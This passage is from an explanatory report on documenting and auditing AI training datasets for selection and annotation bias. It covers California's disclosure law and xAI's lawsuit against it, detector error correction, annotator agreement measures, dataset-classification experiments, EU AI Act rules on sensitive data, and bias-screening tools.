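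In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard arguments on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so it will not settle the constitutional questions. xAI must comply in the meantime, and has already published a summary that, like OpenAI's, names only broad groups of data.

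Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a broad ruling could threaten AI disclosure rules across the United States. The Knight Institute's brief supporting the law, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give people accurate information about products.

### Contents and reasons

More detailed summaries might not be enough. Orr argues that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why its makers included it, and that people can't challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Developers build datasets by trial and error, but their documents describe the work as a tidy series of steps and leave out the alternatives they considered. For example, Salamandra's datasheet gives the quality threshold of 0.8 but doesn't explain why the team preferred it to 0.7, or which documents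 a lower threshold would have kept.

This is a fair criticism, although California's law does require one kind of reason. Developers must state whether they cleaned or processed the data and, if so, why. Since the law sets no level of detail, a developer might answer only that it wanted to improve quality.

Orr may also underrate lists of contents. Deas and colleagues could find from the text alone that FineWeb-Edu contained almost no AAL, without knowing why its developers made their choices. Stated reasons can also mislead, because a developer who writes them down afterwards can choose the most flattering ones. A record made at the time would be more reliable, such as a table of the thresholds the team tried and the share of each language that survived.

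Companies have three main objections to saying more. The first is trade secrecy. xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. Sokhansanj thinks this claim is weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries without apparent difficulty, but this may have been easy because the summaries are so general. The objection would be stronger against a duty to give reasons, since a company's tests of its filters could be more valuable to a rival than the fact that it uses public web pages.

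Legislators could reduce this problem by letting companies give the details only to a regulator. California's SB 53, another AI transparency law, already lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. Retention rates for different dialects would also reveal less than a list of sources.

The second objection is copyright. Orr notes that lawsuits by copyright holders have given developers a reason to say as little as possible, because a named source could become evidence against them. Even a copyright case doesn't guarantee a full list. In one, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, from a 17-year period, that it had used in training. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge said this seemed "rather fanciful".

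The third objection is that documentation takes work, which is a bigger problem for small research teams than for large companies. Arda and colleagues report that 16% of authors surveyed after the 2025 NeurIPS dataset track had difficulty submitting, mainly because of hosting rules and Croissant metadata. Language models can help by drafting the metadata from a paper. The best of the 24 systems that Arda and colleagues tested scored 0.709 out of 1, and systems struggled most with the long answers about responsible AI. No system can recover facts that a dataset's makers never recorded, so recording them during the work would probably save more effort than automating the form later.

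### From describing a skew to reducing it

Documenting a skew in a dataset, however accurately, does not remove it. The Salamandra team changed its corpus by doubling the weight of Catalan; the datasheet only reported the change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that organisations refuse to register any training dataset without a datasheet. This rule would exclude undocumented datasets but accept one whose datasheet stated that every annotator was a young man from the same city. To exclude that dataset, the organisation would also need a rule about who should label the data.

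Documentation can help a dataset's users correct a skew, but only if it comes with enough data. In the earlier example, a comment should have had a toxicity rating of 3.3 for a product whose users were half from group A and half from group B. But 90% of the annotators were from group A, so their average rating was only 3.06.

Suppose the maker publishes the average and a datasheet that describes the pool. The user knows that B is underrepresented and that

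0.9a + 0.1b = 3.06

where a and b are the two groups' average ratings. This equation has many solutions. Both groups might have given 3.06, in which case no correction is needed. Or A might have given 2.9 and B 4.5, in which case the right figure for this product is 3.7. The datasheet warns the user about the pool but doesn't show which correction to make.

If the maker also publishes each group's average (3.0 for A and 3.6 for B), the user can calculate 3.3 directly. Publishing individual answers would also let the user correct for other characteristics, but in a small pool it could reveal who the annotators are. Group averages carry less of that risk and add only two numbers per comment.

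## How can a dataset be audited for selection and annotation bias?

A datasheet contains only what the dataset's makers chose to record, so anyone who wants to know about a particular skew often has to measure it. An audit can follow six steps, most of which need data that companies keep private.

| Step | What the auditor needs | Possible for outsiders if the dataset is closed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the intended use and the reference population | A description of the product and its users | Yes |
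| 2. Compare the dataset's composition with that population | A random sample of the dataset, and outside statistics | No |
| 3. Compare the data before and after each filter | The raw data, or the removed items | No, though they can run a published filter on other text |
| 4. Have a different annotator pool relabel a sample | The items, labels and original instructions | No |
| 5. Compare agreement within and between groups of annotators | Each annotator's answers and background | No |
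| 6. Train models on alternative versions and test them | Every version, and computing power | No, they can only test the finished model |

Deas and colleagues studied African American Language (AAL) only in public datasets because they could not examine the data behind GPT-4o or Llama 3.

### Composition and filters

An audit starts by defining the dataset's intended use and the reference population. Torralba and Efros write in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) that it makes little sense to talk about a bias-free picture of the world without specifying the observer and the task. For the toxicity classifier described earlier, an auditor might specify that it will screen comments on one British forum, and use all comments posted there in a year as the reference population.

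Suppose the forum's user survey suggests that people under 25 write 20% of its comments, but they wrote only 12% of a random sample of 1,000 comments from the dataset. The random error is typically about 1 percentage point, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. But the survey may be skewed too, for example if young people rarely answer it. Torralba and Efros point out that any reference for the visual world would itself be a dataset and could also be biased. Using two independent references therefore helps, as with the two estimates of how much of the web is in English.

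In the third step, the auditor calculates each group's retention rate after every filter to identify which filter caused any loss. The auditor then reads a random sample of the removed items to see whether that filter removed spam or ordinary writing.

Totals for a group can hide changes within it. C4 exists with and without its word filter, so Deas and colleagues could compare the grammar of the AAL texts in each version. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most frequent feature they detected in the unfiltered version but far less common in the filtered one. They suggest that the filter may therefore affect AAL speakers differently depending on region and class.

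### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Auditors can't read billions of documents, so they use software to detect dialects, names or faces, but the software makes mistakes. Deas and colleagues used a detector to find African American Language (AAL) in C4, then asked three AAL speakers to check texts it had marked. The table shows how often the speakers found features of AAL in those texts.

| Detector's score | Documents in C4 | Share with AAL features |
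|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% |

When each band was weighted by its number of documents, only about 42% of the texts had features of AAL. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The texts with the highest scores were the least likely to contain AAL, so a stricter threshold would not have solved the problem.

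If the detector's error rates are known, the auditor can correct the total. The true positive rate is the share of real AAL documents that the detector marks, and the false positive rate is the share of other documents that it marks. If p is the true share of AAL, then

observed rate = true positive rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

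Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains. Suppose a detector marks 0.10% of documents as AAL, with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The corrected share is

(0.10% − 0.05%) / (60% − 0.05%) ≈ 0.083%

The corrected total is close to the observed one only because two large errors nearly cancel out. The detector misses 40% of the AAL documents, and half of the documents it marks as AAL are not AAL.

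The corrected share is very sensitive to the false positive rate, and would be 0.033% if that rate were 0.08%. The rate is also hard to measure, since 10,000 documents without AAL would produce only about five false positives. It takes less work to have people check a sample of the marked documents. If they confirm half, the true share is 0.10% × 50% / 60%, which is again 0.083%. The auditor still needs the true positive rate, which is hard to estimate from a random sample of unmarked documents because almost none would contain AAL. Testing the detector on known AAL texts, such as transcripts or tweets, is easier, but it may perform differently on those than on web pages.

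### When the errors change

If a detector's error rates are the same for two datasets, its mistakes shrink the measured difference between them but don't reverse it. Suppose a filter cuts the true share of AAL from 0.10% to 0.05%. With the error rates above, the observed share falls from 0.11% to 0.08%, so the auditor measures a 27% drop instead of the true 50%.

A bigger problem arises when the error rates change. Suppose a filter leaves AAL's true share at 0.10% but removes most lists of search terms, so that the false positive rate falls from 0.05% to 0.01%. The observed share drops from 0.11% to 0.07%, and the filter wrongly appears to have cut AAL's share by more than a third.

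The same problem affects comparisons between groups. If software recognises the names of 90% of German women but only 60% of Chinese women, a dataset with equal numbers of each will appear to have a third fewer Chinese women than German women. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the correction needs unbiased error rates for the specific application. An auditor should therefore measure these rates separately for each group and each version of the data.

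The share of documents marked as AAL falls from about 0.03% in FineWeb to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. Part of this drop could come from a change in the detector's error rates, because a filter for educational value also removes lists of search terms. That change probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Even if only 42% of the marked documents in FineWeb were really AAL, and all of those in FineWeb-Edu were, the share would still have fallen about fourteenfold, assuming the detector found the same proportion of real AAL in both.

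### Relabelling and agreement

To check the labels, the auditor has a new pool of annotators label a random sample of items using the original instructions. If the instructions changed too, the auditor couldn't tell which change had affected the labels. A second group from the original pool should label the same items, to show how much two groups differ by chance.

Which annotator pools to compare depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues excluded African American and LGBTQ people from their control pool to isolate the effect of identity, but ordinary annotator pools are mixed. An auditor who wants to know how much a new pool would change a dataset's existing labels should compare it with a pool recruited like the original.

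Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, offer a way to find out which groups of annotators have distinct views. For each group, they calculate

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

A value near 1 means a group's members agree with outsiders about as much as with each other. A higher value suggests that they share a view that differs from other people's. A value below 1 means they agree more with outsiders than with each other, possibly because the group combines people with different views.

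To test whether a value could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues randomly reassigned the annotators' demographic profiles many times and recalculated the index each time. Every answer stays with the annotator who gave it, so the test accounts for one person's answers being related. The table shows some of their results for the 350 chatbot conversations in DICES.

| Group | Annotators | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
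|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither men nor women as a whole had an index significantly different from 1, so an audit by gender alone would have missed these patterns. White men agreed with each other partly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". The low value for Asian women fits Homan and colleagues' earlier finding that South Asian and East Asian women differed in opposite directions from white annotators.

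The groups are small, however, and testing many of them makes false alarms likely. Of the four indices in the table, only the one for white men remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, and it is based on nine people. A high index also doesn't show that a group's labels are better. The index is most useful for deciding which groups to recruit more people from for the next round of labelling.

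### Training on alternative versions

The most direct way to learn whether a skew matters is to train the same model on versions of the data that were filtered differently. The versions should have the same number of tokens, and each should be used for several training runs, so that differences in size or random variation between runs aren't mistaken for effects of the filter.

Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained small models on 3.2 billion tokens from each of seven web datasets. The models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia articles about equally well, with perplexities of 44.6 and 45.4 (lower is better). On Paloma, a broader collection that includes text from Twitter and Reddit, their perplexities were 54.3 and 66.3. A developer who tested only on Wikipedia would have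 concluded that FineWeb-Edu's educational filter had little effect on prediction. To check the filter's effect on a dialect, the developer would also test on texts in that dialect that were not used for training.

### Can a classifier tell datasets apart?

One way to audit datasets for bias is to train a classifier to identify which dataset an item came from. If the datasets were random samples of the same world, the classifier would do no better than chance. Torralba and Efros tried this with images from 12 datasets, and their classifier identified the right dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% by chance. Even a classifier given only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

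Newer datasets are much larger and more varied, but classifiers have also improved. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a classifier to identify which of three large web image datasets an image came from. It reached 84.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 33.3%. As a control, they split a single dataset at random into several artificial ones. A classifier could learn to tell these apart only by memorising individual images, which stopped working as the number of images grew.

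The same approach works for text. Mansour and Heckel's classifier identified which dataset a passage came from, C4, FineWeb or RefinedWeb, with 74.8% accuracy, although all three come from Common Crawl and went through similar filtering. Formatting was part of the reason. Removing line breaks, list markers and similar features from C4 and FineWeb reduced accuracy at telling the two apart from 87.4% to 72.4%, where chance would be 50%.

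If a classifier can tell datasets apart with high accuracy, they differ systematically, but the difference isn't necessarily unfair, and the accuracy doesn't show which dataset is closer to the reference population. For example, if one dataset's makers had deleted every full stop, a classifier could identify its documents almost perfectly. Mansour and Heckel first called such differences "bias" but switched to "fingerprints" so that readers wouldn't confuse them with social stereotypes. Liu and He similarly point out that a dataset of indoor furniture would be mostly free of social bias but very unrepresentative of the world.

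Classifiers may tell datasets apart by image resolution rather than by what the images show. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) took classifiers trained on the same three image datasets and tested them on 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures, each 100 pixels wide. The classifiers assigned between 75% and 83% of the textures to DataComp, which has many images of about that size. Resizing all images to the same dimensions before training had left traces of their original resolution.

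Saleknia and Sabokrou then sorted the real images into three clusters by content, without using the dataset labels. The clusters matched the datasets only 47% of the time. They conclude that the datasets differ little in content, but clustering mainly finds the largest differences between images, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, so a dataset with half as many pictures of darker-skinned people as the others could easily pass this test.

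An auditor can learn more from the items a classifier is most certain about than from its overall accuracy. Torralba and Efros examined such items and found that one dataset favoured side views of cars and another favoured racing cars. An auditor could train a classifier to separate the documents a filter kept from those it removed, then read the documents in each group that it classifies with the most certainty.

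This method also gives limited information about closed datasets. Mansour and Heckel found that text generated by a model retains identifiable features of its training data, and they used these to estimate how much of the data came from each source. But an outsider needs samples of the possible sources to train the classifier, and the estimate doesn't show which social groups are missing.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

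Most of these comparisons require knowing people's ethnicity, gender or other characteristics, and the best source is usually the people themselves. The annotators whose answers Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed had signed consent forms and could choose "prefer not to answer" for every demographic question. An auditor can ask annotators or loan applicants in this way, but usually can't ask the people who wrote the web pages in a dataset.

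An auditor can instead infer group membership from a name, face or way of writing. These guesses are sometimes wrong, and they create a sensitive record about people who may have chosen not to disclose the information. Keeping only the totals and deleting the guesses about individuals reduces the privacy risk. The categories can also do harm. Zhao and colleagues warn that recording gender as binary reinforces the idea that only two genders exist, and that racial categories can make social groups seem natural.

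EU law generally prohibits the processing of certain sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added and which has been in force since 27 July 2026, provides an exception for detecting and correcting bias. An organisation that relies on it must meet six main conditions:

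- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- It limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- It allows only authorised people to see the data and documents their access.
- It does not transfer the data to other parties or let them access it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
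- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The AI Act already had a similar exception for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, if the possible bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A city could use the exception to check whether software that scores permit applications treats ethnic groups differently. The article does not require these newly covered organisations to look for bias.

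The conditions protect people's privacy but make independent audits harder. The ban on access by other parties appears to prevent a company from giving the individual records to an outside auditor. The company must also delete the records, so nobody can repeat the analysis on them later. It could still keep and publish anonymous aggregate figures, such as the retention rate for each group.

### Automated bias-screening tools

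Some tools avoid the need for sensitive data by looking for bias in the content itself. *FairSense-AI* (2025) presents one for text and images and contrasts it with Microsoft's Fairlearn, which measures fairness numerically. Tools that judge one item at a time can't detect selection bias, because they can't examine items left out of the dataset.

The Vector Institute (2026), a Canadian research institute, released UnBias-Plus in June 2026 to detect and rewrite biased language in "written content and AI training datasets". Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026), in *UnBias-Plus*, tested two versions of the tool on 350 news items, half of them biased, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. By those scores, the rewrites removed 57.5% and 60.6% of the bias. The paper reports no tests on forum comments, ordinary web pages or different dialects, so the published tests support a much narrower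 use than the institute describes.

The test items came from BABE, a collection of 3,700 news sentences in which trained experts marked biased language. According to *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (2021), agreement between these experts was only 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This was higher than in earlier datasets, but still low enough that the expert labels used to judge the tool are themselves uncertain.

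UnBias-Plus also flags a lot of text that the experts considered unbiased. On the Vector Institute's own leaderboard, six of ten versions labelled unbiased articles as biased more than half the time. As with harm filters, more of a tool's flags are mistakes when real cases are rare. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula, where p is again the true share:

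share of flags that are correct = (true positive rate × p) / (true positive rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

Suppose a tool flags 90% of biased articles and 50% of unbiased ones. If half of the articles are biased, 64% of its flags are correct, but this falls to 9% if only 5% of the articles are biased.

Radwan and colleagues recommend using UnBias-Plus as an assistant whose suggestions people can reject, not as a final authority on fairness. Before using any such tool on a training dataset, a developer should have people label a random sample of the data, then use those labels to calculate the tool's error rates for each dialect and subject.
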